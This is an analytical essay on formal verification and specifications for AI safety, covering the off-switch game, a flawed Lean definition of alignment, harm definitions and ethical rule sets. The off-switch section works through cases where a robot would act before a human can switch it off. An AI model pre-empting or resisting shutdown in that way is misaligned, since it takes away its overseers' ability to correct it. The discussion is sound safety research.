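Without such an assertion, a program that multiplies every dose by ten can exit normally. This is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The "should" in this definition refers mostly to what the developers intended, so it is normative only if we assume that software ought to do what they intended.

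*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends other narrow targets for early proofs, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. For the synthesiser, the value judgement lies in choosing which pathogens to list. If somebody replaced smallpox on the list with the ingredients of a vaccine, engineers could prove just as rigorously that the machine never makes those ingredients.

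### The robot that waits for permission

A common fear about advanced AI is that a system will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proved that, under certain conditions, a robot does better if it doesn't disable its off switch.

In the "off-switch game", a robot is considering an action. U is how much a person, H, wants the action, and switching the robot off has value 0. The robot tries to maximise U but doesn't know what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let H decide. If H knows U and lets the robot proceed only when U is positive, waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting can't be worse than always acting or always switching off.

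*If H always chooses in line with U, waiting is at least as good for the robot as acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.*

Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because H stops the robot when U is −10.

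The theorem depends on H choosing well. If H makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting at once when e is above 0.4. The theorem also depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a perfect H. If it is certain that U is positive, it loses by waiting for an H who sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that keeps learning about H may therefore have less and less reason to wait.

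The theorem uses U to represent value but does not specify what is valuable. Suppose H is a poisoner and the action is a lethal injection, which he probably wants to give but may have second thoughts about. With the same numbers, the robot should wait for his permission and then inject. If instead a nurse controls the switch and would always stop the injection, waiting is worth 0 to the robot and acting is worth 2, so it should inject before she can use the switch.

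The theorem remains true if U is reversed for both the robot and the person with the switch, but it can become false if U is reversed for only one of them. It requires the two to agree on U, whatever U is.

The same four researchers had introduced a more general framework in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or an assistance game. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes it as a game in which a human and an AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. In the best strategies, the human teaches and the AI learns and asks questions. The paper suggests verifying that an AI in such a game is "provably beneficial to the human".

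One simple guarantee of this kind follows from the definition. The robot can choose to do nothing, so if H and the robot play the best pair of strategies, H can expect at least as much reward as with a robot that does nothing. This assumes that the world model is accurate and that the robot starts with reasonable beliefs about what H might want. But "beneficial" means only that H gets more of what H wants, so the guarantee holds even if H wants to commit arson.

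### A definition of "aligned" in Lean

The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility has a famous theorem behind it, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised it in Lean. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
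- Transitivity: if it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, it likes p at least as much as r.
- Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers p to q, it still prefers p after mixing both with the same amount of a third lottery.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, it has a utility function u and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

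Value enters here through the preference relation. The axioms require it to be orderly but don't restrict what it favours. If all of an agent's preferences are reversed, they still satisfy the axioms, with −u replacing u as the utility function. So for every rational agent that wants patients out of pain, there could be an equally rational one that wants them in agony. The theorem holds whether or not people *ought* to obey the axioms, which is a separate normative question.

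Li then defines what it means for an AI's preferences to be aligned. The user supplies the humans' preferences and a list of catastrophic outcomes. The AI must satisfy the four axioms and two further conditions, which Li explains in both English and Lean. Comparing the two versions reveals three problems.

The first condition is deference. In English, the AI should prefer p to q if humans prefer p to everything they prefer q to. The Lean version mistakenly swaps p and q in the "if" clause. Suppose p is agony and q is relief. People prefer relief to anything they prefer agony to, so under the Lean version an aligned AI must like agony at least as much as relief.

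The second condition, safety, is stated in English as a requirement that if a lottery carries any risk of catastrophe, the AI must prefer some other lottery. The Lean version requires only that there be a lottery the AI likes at least as much, which can be the same lottery. Every AI meets this condition because every lottery is at least as good as itself.

The third problem is that Li's continuity axiom contradicts the independence axiom unless the agent never prefers one option to another. The usual continuity axiom applies when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r. Li's version also applies when p and q are equally good, so q can be p itself. The axiom then implies that some mixture of p with something worse is better than pure p, while independence implies that the mixture is worse.

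An AI that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies the deference and safety conditions, whatever humans want and whatever counts as a catastrophe. So the definition, as printed, counts an AI as aligned exactly when it is indifferent to everything, including human extinction. Lean can't detect this problem because it doesn't compare the code with the English description.

All three mistakes are easy to fix, but the corrected definition would still not specify what the humans prefer. If the user enters a torturer's preferences and lists "the patient recovers" as a catastrophe, an AI that shares those preferences will count as aligned.

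Li also offers a guarantee for systems that learn a reward function from human comparisons, though the code assumes it as an axiom instead of proving it. If the comparisons contain no direct contradictions and the learned model fits them, the model's preferences are complete and transitive. The guarantee would still apply if someone reversed every comparison in the data.

### When the user has to supply the values

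Guaranteed safe AI is an approach built on a world model, a specification and a verifier. People have to write a particular specification before the approach can produce a proof, so the proof assumes particular values. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is unusually explicit about where these values come from. It defines the specification as encoding society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by "collective deliberation".

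The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table below adds a last column for who would have to supply the values.

| Level | Specification | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody explicitly |
| 1 | A pool of people judges whether the system is safe | The judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | The writers and the AI's reading of their words |
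| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties | The engineers |
| 4 | Formulas that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | The engineers and the networks' training data |
| 5 | Formulas that an AI writes and people audit part by part | The AI, subject to the auditors |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety | The engineers, on many more questions |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Everyone, by some rule for combining their wants |

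The higher levels generally require more normative content. A typical level 3 specification is that a robot arm must not hit anyone, which hardly anybody disputes. Level 7 would require settling every conflict between people's wants, including the one between the patient who wants her dose and the director who wants to save money.

One of the paper's examples is a driverless car with a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by importance. Suppose the car can avoid a cyclist only by crossing a solid line. If the rule about cyclists ranks higher, a car that crosses the line can pass verification. If somebody reverses the ranking, that car fails and one that hits the cyclist passes. Unlike the off-switch theorem, the theorem about the first car no longer holds after the swap. The verification method still works, because it certifies whichever car fits the rulebook supplied.

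Setting a numerical threshold for safety also involves a value judgment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that engineers later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. A verifier might prove that an AI system is at least as reliable as a modern bridge. Whether that is reliable enough depends on what happens when the system fails and on what people gain from using it.

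Choosing what to include in the world model can be a normative decision, even though the model looks purely descriptive. The model has to be detailed enough to express the specification. If the hospital's model tracks the drug in the patient's blood but not her pain, a specification written in the model's terms can't refer to her pain. The paper requires the model to cover all effects relevant to the specification, so an effect that the people who wrote the specification didn't care about can be missing from both the specification and the model.

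### What has changed by 2026

Of the three components, the verifier has clearly improved since the paper appeared in 2024. Anthropic reports that Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. A month later, Claude proved properties of software libraries already in use. The 2024 paper had also proposed using AI to secure existing software, but by rewriting old code.

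Those proofs are a success for the general approach, though what they prove is modest. The specification is roughly level 3, and the model of the world includes nothing outside the computer. The proofs are also about ordinary programs, so they don't establish that a language model or a robot will behave well among people.

The 2024 paper also ranks verifiers, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. The library proofs fall short of level 10 because nobody will read 180 million lines of Rocq. According to the paper, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could follow. People still have to read the statement being proved.

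Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a similar shift in commercial software. An Anthropic employee had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages, mostly in Lean, and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run proves the code correct. Like Miranda, they think the hard part is now the specification, along with the model of the software. Their company sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the argument fits the evidence from the libraries.

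### Asking a theorem prover to solve alignment

If an AI can prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, perhaps it could also solve alignment. Some alignment researchers hope that the field's central concepts have simple mathematical solutions. These concepts include corrigibility, a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off, and value learning, how a system learns what people want.

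The hope rests on precedents such as probability theory and expected utility. Both are short theories, and theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that a few plausible requirements lead to them almost uniquely. They were hard to discover, but an expert can recognise their merits within days. If corrigibility has a theory like this, an AI could search for it by generating simple mathematical structures and keeping those with many short theorems that often help to prove or refute other statements. People would add requirements of their own and examine the results.

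A system that only does mathematics might also be relatively safe to build. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a hypothetical AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns little about the world outside mathematics and computer science. Kornai and colleagues had a similar motive for their plan to confine AI systems to theorem proving in a sandbox.

However, usefulness in mathematics is a poor guide to usefulness in alignment. Expected utility theory is equally elegant whether the agent wants agony or relief. A search for simple, fruitful structures could just as easily find an efficient design for a dangerous agent, as even supporters of the idea acknowledge.

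The usual reply to the proposal is that finding the right statement is harder than proving it, since there is no agreed formula for "this system is aligned". Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* illustrates the difficulty in an easier case, where a paper already contained the informal statements. The company's researchers found the definitions and theorem statements harder to write than the proofs, and they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until human auditors could read them. Li's definition shows what can happen without that kind of audit.

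Supporters can answer that a few pieces of alignment already have formal statements. The off-switch theorem gives a precise condition under which a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone, and its proof takes a few lines. A theorem with unrealistic assumptions may still be worth having if researchers test the assumptions and then weaken them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI systems could help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates give different results. The last seems especially promising, because people often find it easier to judge a case than a formula.

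Some alignment questions are entirely about what a system will do or what a person wants, and a prover can work on these without a normative axiom once somebody has defined the terms. Questions about what ought to happen do require such an axiom.

| Question | Does answering it require a normative axiom? |
|---|---|
| Can any input make this program misuse its memory? | No. A model of the machine defines the fault. |
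| Will the robot let H switch it off? | No. This depends on its goal, its beliefs and its options. |
| If H chooses in a stated way, will the system learn what H wants? | No. H's wants are facts about H. |
| If the system builds a successor, will the two have the same goal? | No. One can compare goals without judging them. |
| Does the system ever assert something that it believes to be false? | No, but somebody must define its beliefs and find a way to detect them. |
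| Did the system persuade H or manipulate H? | Partly. The line between fair and unfair influence is partly moral. |
| Does the system avoid harming people? | Yes, unless somebody stipulates what "harm" means. The stipulation then needs a defence. |
| How often may a driverless car kill someone? | Yes. |
| Who should hold the off-switch? | Yes. |

The hope for simple solutions is more plausible for the "no" rows, which resemble questions that mathematicians have answered before, than for the others. Some moral theories are simple, such as the view that only pleasure matters, but their simplicity is weak evidence that they are true.

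A prover can still help with the normative questions by working out what proposed answers imply. Suppose a hospital decides that the patient should always be able to stop the robot and that the robot must never leave a patient in agony. A prover could show that the rules conflict when a confused patient in agony presses the switch. The staff would then have to decide which rule to change.

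## Can the normative content be kept in a small, separate specification?

When a prover finds a conflict between two rules and the hospital's staff decide which rule to change, each does what it is good at. Many people would like to generalize this division of labor, so that experts and machines settle the facts and the proofs while the public, or people it appoints, judges a short list of normative axioms. Bringsjord and colleagues had a similar idea in 2006 when they kept the ethical code apart from an "ethics-free" ontology, and guaranteed safe AI likewise separates the specification from the world model.

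A proof that a system behaves well needs a normative axiom somewhere, but the barrier theorems don't stop engineers from putting all such axioms on one page. The difficulty is making sure that the page contains the moral decisions and that readers can tell what they are agreeing to.

### One in a million

Suppose a hospital requires its robots to keep the yearly risk of death below one in a million. Two statisticians could agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether it complies, even though the rule is short and everything in it except the number looks purely statistical.

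One reason is that the rule doesn't specify a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom then die. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. With either treatment, 20 per cent of patients die. Whether a robot may give them depends on which baseline the hospital uses to count deaths.

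| What counts towards the limit | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Every death among treated patients | 20%: fails | 20%: fails |
| The rise in the death rate compared with no treatment | None, since it falls by 30 points: passes | None, since it falls by 30 points: passes |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0%: passes | 10%: **fails** |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. The hospital can respect that preference by choosing the last row. But to choose between the second and third rows, the hospital must decide whether saving some patients can make up for killing others, which ethicists have long disputed.

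The rule also leaves open how to add up risks. If a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and the limit applies to their average risk, it allows a total of 0.01 expected deaths a year. The robot could put all of that risk on one patient, who would face a 1 per cent chance of dying. Applying the limit to each patient separately rules this out, but if 10 million patients across a country each face a risk just under the limit, about ten of them will die every year. If the limit applies instead to the chance that any of them dies, the average patient's risk has to be below about one in ten trillion.

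A limit on risk also depends on the period it covers. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million risk of death every year for fifty years has about a one in 20,000 chance of dying from it. If a robot exposes patients to radiation now and some of them die of cancer in thirty years, the hospital must decide which year's limit those deaths count against, and whether later deaths matter less.

Finally, somebody has to decide whose deaths count and whether they count equally. The rule might cover only patients, or also nurses, visitors and people who would have died within a week anyway. As written, it treats a death at 90 like a death at 20, whereas health services often weigh them differently. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, mentions that Britain's National Health Service values treatments by the years of life they save, weighted by the quality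 of those years. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a "value of a statistical life", based on what people would pay to avoid similar risks.

Real safety documents leave such choices open too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The reviewers found that it didn't define "severe harm", so they had to write their own definition. They looked at New York's RAISE Act, which sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people dead or severely injured, or a billion dollars of property damage. The UK's National Protective Security Authority defines severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or economic damage in the billions of pounds. The reviewers settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or a billion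 in economic damage.

An accident that killed 60 people would therefore cross New York's threshold for deaths but not the reviewers'. Both official definitions also apply to a single incident, so a system that killed 40 people every month in separate accidents would never reach either definition's death threshold.

None of this rules out a small, separate specification. The hospital can write down whose deaths count, against what baseline, over what period and how to add them up, and the result would fit on a page that most people could follow. But people who approved only the one-line version would have left most of the moral decisions to whoever programmed the statistics.

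### What the model leaves out

Some value choices are harder to put in a separate specification because they are part of the world model, like the decision to track the drug in a patient's blood but not her pain. Suppose the hospital's model covers only one ward, and the robots there use up a drug that patients elsewhere in the building need. If some of those patients die, the proof about the robots is still valid, because the model doesn't include anyone outside the ward.

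The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had trouble locating a boundary of this kind. They couldn't tell whether the safety case's claims covered only the model's weights, the weights and the software around them, or also the people and organisation using the model.

A specification can depend on ethical choices that it doesn't state. The Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car should save, didn't include race or ethnicity in its scenarios. Its designers might say that this keeps racial prejudice out of the results. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that the omission is then an ethical choice. The results no longer describe the culture accurately, since they omit a widespread bias, and nobody has examined the other preferences in the data on ethical grounds. The omission may well be right, but a reader who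 saw only the car's specification, "follow the preferences in the data", wouldn't know about it.

The hospital could ask its modellers to publish a list of what they left out and why. This would help with omissions the modellers noticed, such as the other wards, but not with effects that never occurred to them.

### Alice keeps her golf clubs

Most people want robots to avoid more than killing, so a natural next step is to replace "death" with "harm". Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some *default action*:

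*harm = Σ P(y′) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))*

Here y is the actual outcome and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Each y′ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(y′) is its probability given everything that happened. The "max" leaves out cases where the default would have been worse. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment for the disease causes no harm on average, and the second causes harm equivalent to 0.1 deaths per patient.

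Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a rival definition. It has a *default utility*, a level of well-being, instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They test for causation by checking whether the alternative would have led to the better outcome, and they can hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. This matters when there are two competing threats. If a heart attack kills a man a millisecond before a cannonball would have, he would have died either way. But by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, they can still conclude that the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

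Omissions are a hard case for any such definition. Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple comparison implies that Alice harmed him, but nearly everyone thinks she merely failed to benefit him.

Both definitions can avoid the wrong conclusion that Alice harms Bob by not giving him the clubs. Richens and colleagues make "Alice doesn't give Bob the clubs" the default action. That is what she did, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Bob's well-being without clubs, and he doesn't fall below it. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default changes, and she harms him by withholding them.

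The definitions disagree about a third version, which Richens and colleagues devised. Alice owes Bob nothing and keeps her clubs. She does not know that Eve is planning to rob Bob. Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a golf club.

| Alice keeps the clubs, and … | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has no claim to them. | No harm | No harm |
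| Bob has paid for them. | Harm | Harm |
| Bob has no claim to them, but Eve robs him because he has no club. | No harm by Alice | **Harm by Alice** |

Eve clearly harmed Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his well-being after the robbery. Bob ends up below that default, and he wouldn't have if Alice had given him the clubs, so the causal definition implies that Alice harmed him too. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context, so they could perhaps use a lower one for Alice, but the reason for lowering it would be that protecting Bob wasn't her responsibility.

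The default-action approach also has awkward cases. Suppose a doctor gives the standard drug and the patient has a rare, terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that if the standard drug is the default action, the approach implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that an action is harmless only compared with the default, and that someone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with giving no drug. The answer is fair, but a person again has to choose the comparison.

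Richens and colleagues say that whoever uses the definition of harm must choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. They also point out that someone has to choose whose idea of well-being to use. For example, if a parent refuses a child ice cream, we may prefer the parent's idea of well-being to the child's.

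The default often depends on what people owe each other, which is a problem for a specification. Richens and colleagues choose "no clubs" as the default because Alice has no ethical obligation to give them. Suppose a robot's specification is "do no harm" and the robot leaves a patient without her painkiller. Engineers can't tell whether it complied until somebody decides whether it owed her the dose, which is the question the specification was supposed to answer.

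Changing the list of options in the model can also change the verdict, even when the specification uses the same word, "harm". Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, Bob would have suffered worse injuries, and the manufacturer can say that the harm was justified. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved and avoided both the stationary car and the fence. If "alert the driver" is added to the model as a third option, and Bob is assumed to be right about his driving, the car's action becomes a harm in a stricter sense, with no worse alternative to excuse it.

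Newer papers supply these inputs differently. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for any pair of actions as what happens to the people who do worse under the action that is better on average. This definition removes the need for a single default, but someone must still decide which pairs matter and how to score the outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares a decision with a baseline decision that turned out well, and takes the measure of "well" as given.

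In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the designer names a harmful event, and the safety theorems concern how much more likely that event becomes when an AI system releases an answer instead of withholding it. The comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. The researchers note that settings where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. In a hospital, for example, withholding a correct warning about an overdose can kill a patient.

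These definitions are still useful. Once the hospital has chosen a measure of well-being, a default and a list of options, a computer can calculate harm, and people who disagree about a case can identify which input they disagree about. Richens and colleagues add another input, λ, which sets how strongly an agent should avoid harm. The agent accepts one unit of expected harm only in return for more than 1 + λ units of expected benefit. At λ = 0 it is indifferent between the two treatments for the disease, and at any higher value it prefers the one that kills nobody. The hospital could put all of these inputs on its page, but writing only the word "harm" would leave them unspecified.

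### Is a complete definition impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a much stronger claim, that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of all cases are harmful. Someone who knows nothing about a case is uncertain by one bit about whether it is harmful. Young calls this quantity H(O), where O is the true answer. The information that the specification I provides about the true answer is I(O; I). If the specification always gives the right verdict, it removes the whole bit of uncertainty, and if it does no better than a coin toss, it removes none. Young's theorem is:

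*I(O; I) < H(O)*

In other words, some uncertainty about harm always remains. Everybody accepts a weaker version with ≤ in place of <, because nothing can remove more uncertainty than there is. The claim therefore depends on ruling out equality.

Young's proof sketch starts from the premise that the true answer is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, so there can't be one. But the first step only restates the conclusion, since no theorem is needed to show that a specification lacking some of the information in the true answer is incomplete.

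Being external also does not imply that anything is missing. Suppose a regulator defines a harmful dose as one that raises the drug's concentration above 10 milligrams per litre. The definition is external to the robot, but an engineer can copy it into the specification, which will then classify every dose correctly. If "external" instead means impossible to capture in text, the theorem is true but assumes its conclusion.

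A shorter paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), derives the inequality from the data processing inequality and the externality of harm. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. It also gives only ≤, so the strict version again depends on the assumption about externality. Young acknowledges in the first paper that the proof relies on debatable assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

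Young also proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree. If their disagreement about 1,000 cases of medical triage amounts to 0.8 bits and the specification accounts for 0.4, then 0.4 bits are missing. This measurement would be useful, but it would not show that the gap must exist. It also isn't clear that the specification has missed anything. People who disagree about whether to treat five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient may know all the facts and lack only a decision about which matters more. A specification can record that decision once somebody makes it.

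Two of Young's informal points are more persuasive than the theorem. First, ideas of harm change, as when people who wrote rules about physical injury later want to include emotional harm. Second, to check whether a definition of harm is complete, people need some independent idea of harm to compare it with. Without one, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not *really* harmful. These points make it likely, though not mathematically certain, that any written definition will miss something.

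### Forbidding too much on purpose

A specification may not need a complete definition of harm, but critics of formal verification for AI argue that it does, at least for the dangers that people worry about most. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, they say, engineers would have to specify every way that a stretch of DNA can do harm. It might be the genome of a new virus, or somebody might insert it into a patient's cells. Harmful misinformation is even harder to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

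Supporters reply that engineers can specify something narrower and more cautious than harm. For a particular machine in a particular setting, they need only define the acceptable states and forbid the rest. The synthesiser could refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board, or any sequence that codes for a protein able to get a virus into a human cell. Supporters admit that the second rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, and that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

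The supporters' case for a short, separate specification is stronger than the critics' case against it for synthesisers, but weaker for conversation. "Make only what is on the list" requires no theory of harm, and anyone can understand it. But it moves the moral judgements to the board, which has to weigh the benefits and dangers of each sequence. The rule about proteins avoids this by being crude, and patients who need the therapies it blocks have to go without them. Accepting that outcome is a normative choice, though an easy one to state and put to a vote.

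Young also recommends hardware limits of this kind. Engineers would physically restrict a robot's speed, force and reach, much as a circuit breaker cuts the current whatever the software does. Such a limit is about as small and separate as a specification can be. The hospital would still have to choose the maximum force, and a limit low enough to prevent injury may leave the robot unable to lift a patient.

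### Four reasonable axioms that contradict each other

Even if people can understand and accept every axiom on a list, the axioms may be inconsistent. As in the example of the surgeon who doesn't operate, a prover could then prove anything, including that a harmful system behaves well.

Eckersley takes examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved many impossibility theorems in this field. Four possible worlds can illustrate one of the simplest. Welfare is measured as a number, and a life with welfare above zero is worth living.

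| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people with welfare 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people with welfare 101, and a vast number of others with welfare 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all with welfare 2 |
| D | As many people as in B, all with welfare 3 |

Each of these four principles seems reasonable:

- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a world worse. So B is at least as good as A.
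- If enough people are badly off, it is at least as good to have everyone equal at a slightly higher level. So C is at least as good as B.
- If two worlds have the same number of people, with perfect equality in both, the one where everyone is better off is better. So D is better than C.
- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. So A, let us suppose, is at least as good as D.

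If we go from D to C to B to A and back to D, we find that D is better than itself. We therefore have to reject at least one of the four principles, but a committee that voted on each separately might well approve them all.

Eckersley points out that learning the ranking from people's choices doesn't help, because whatever ranking the system learns must still violate one of the principles. Philosophers often argue for giving up one principle, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which one to give up. Eckersley recommends making the system uncertain about what is better.

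The system must be uncertain about at least two of the four comparisons. If it accepts that D is better than C, that C is at least as good as B, and that B is at least as good as A, then it is committed to D being better than A, which makes the fourth principle false rather than doubtful. Eckersley also proves that if the system assigns a probability to every possible ranking, at least one of the four principles must have a probability of at least a quarter of being violated. This is because each ranking violates at least one principle, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1. For a cycle of n principles, the minimum is 1/n.

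An uncertain system still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests it might ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, but admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is another default, with the same drawbacks as in the definitions of harm.

A painkiller robot doesn't decide how many people will exist, so its designers can ignore worlds A to D. Eckersley is concerned with systems that help allocate doctors' time and money, whose decisions affect how long people live, how well, and how many children they have. Even for these systems, the contradiction arises only if the specification ranks all outcomes. A specification that only sets limits, such as the limit on deaths, doesn't rank D against A.

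Limits can conflict too, but usually only in some situations. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) calls a situation an "impasse" when no possible decision obeys the axioms. The confused patient in agony who presses the off-switch creates an impasse, and the hospital might use its rules for years before that happens. Writing the axioms formally helps find such cases in advance, which is a strong reason to do it.

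Abramowitz and Mattei also distinguish axioms about outcomes from axioms about how someone reaches a decision. "Do what the patient would choose" and "decide by asking the patient" may lead to the same dose every time. A robot that never asks but always guesses correctly obeys the first and breaks the second. A system trained only on records of situations and outcomes can't learn the difference, and an inspector who sees only those records can't detect it. So the list has to specify which rule is meant, even when both would always lead to the same treatment.

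### Principles from ethics, facts from data

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes a design that strictly separates normative from factual content. Ethics supplies three principles, and data answer only factual questions. The system's behaviour consists of *action plans*, each combining an act with the reasons for it. Applying a principle to a plan logically yields a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. Surveys or machine learning then determine whether it is true.

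One plan is for an ambulance to use its siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. Under the principle of generalisation, the test proposition is that sirens would still speed ambulances up if they all used them on every trip, emergency or not. If a survey finds that most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A plan restricted to emergencies could pass.

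Three principles are few enough for a public debate, which makes this the closest of the existing designs to the original hope.

The list still leaves out some normative content, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. The principle of autonomy forbids an act if the driver must believe that it is inconsistent with other people's ethical plans, and being injured is inconsistent with most plans. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver should brake. Not braking would violate the pedestrian's autonomy, because the driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape. The driver can rationally believe that braking might not cause a collision, even if that is improbable, so braking doesn't violate the autonomy of the person behind.

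But pedestrians do sometimes jump out of the way. There must be a threshold between "improbable" and "not rationally believable", and it determines whose injury counts. Setting it is the same kind of decision as choosing one in a million. The three principles don't include it, and traffic data would not settle it. Kim and colleagues could make the choice explicit by adding it to the list, which would then be slightly longer.

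### Rules written by experts

In another approach, experts write rules for one robot at a time instead of relying on general principles. These are called SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). A rule for the painkiller robot might be: *when the patient asks for a dose, give it within ten minutes, unless less than four hours have passed since the last one, in which case tell her when she can have it.* The "unless" clauses are called hedge clauses. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), they are meant to adjust the weight of principles such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm depending on the situation.

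Lawyers, ethicists and philosophers can write such rules without knowing how to program, because the formal language resembles English. Since they come from different fields, their rules often clash. A lawyer might add that when the patient seems confused, the robot must do nothing until a nurse arrives. If a confused patient asks for a dose and the nurse is twenty minutes away, the robot can't obey both rules.

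Software can find such problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps people write and debug the rules. It is built from components that researchers had already used in nine case studies. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) applies two kinds of check to an assistive robot. One looks for clashes between pairs of rules as the robot carries them out over time, and the other analyses the whole set together. If the experts can't find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, they conclude that nobody can build a compliant robot for that job.

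These rules are separate from the code and easy to read, but they aren't a short list of axioms. Each new situation may need another rule, and each time limit, such as "ten minutes," is a small moral judgement about how long someone may be left in pain. The checks also can't establish whether a consistent set of rules is a good one. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the rules a precise logical form but leaves the ethical questions to the expert consultation stage, and says the whole system still needs an ethical review.

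The rules govern how a robot responds to particular conditions, not what it is trying to achieve overall. Two robots could obey the same rulebook while one tries to relieve pain and the other tries to save money. They would behave differently in situations the rulebook doesn't cover, and people who judge only the rules will miss that difference.

### Naming a judge instead

The shortest specifications are indirect, naming a person or procedure that settles the values instead of listing them. An example is "in disputed cases, do what the hospital's ethics committee would approve." More ambitious versions refer to the outcome of an idealised process, such as what everyone affected would agree on after years of informed discussion.

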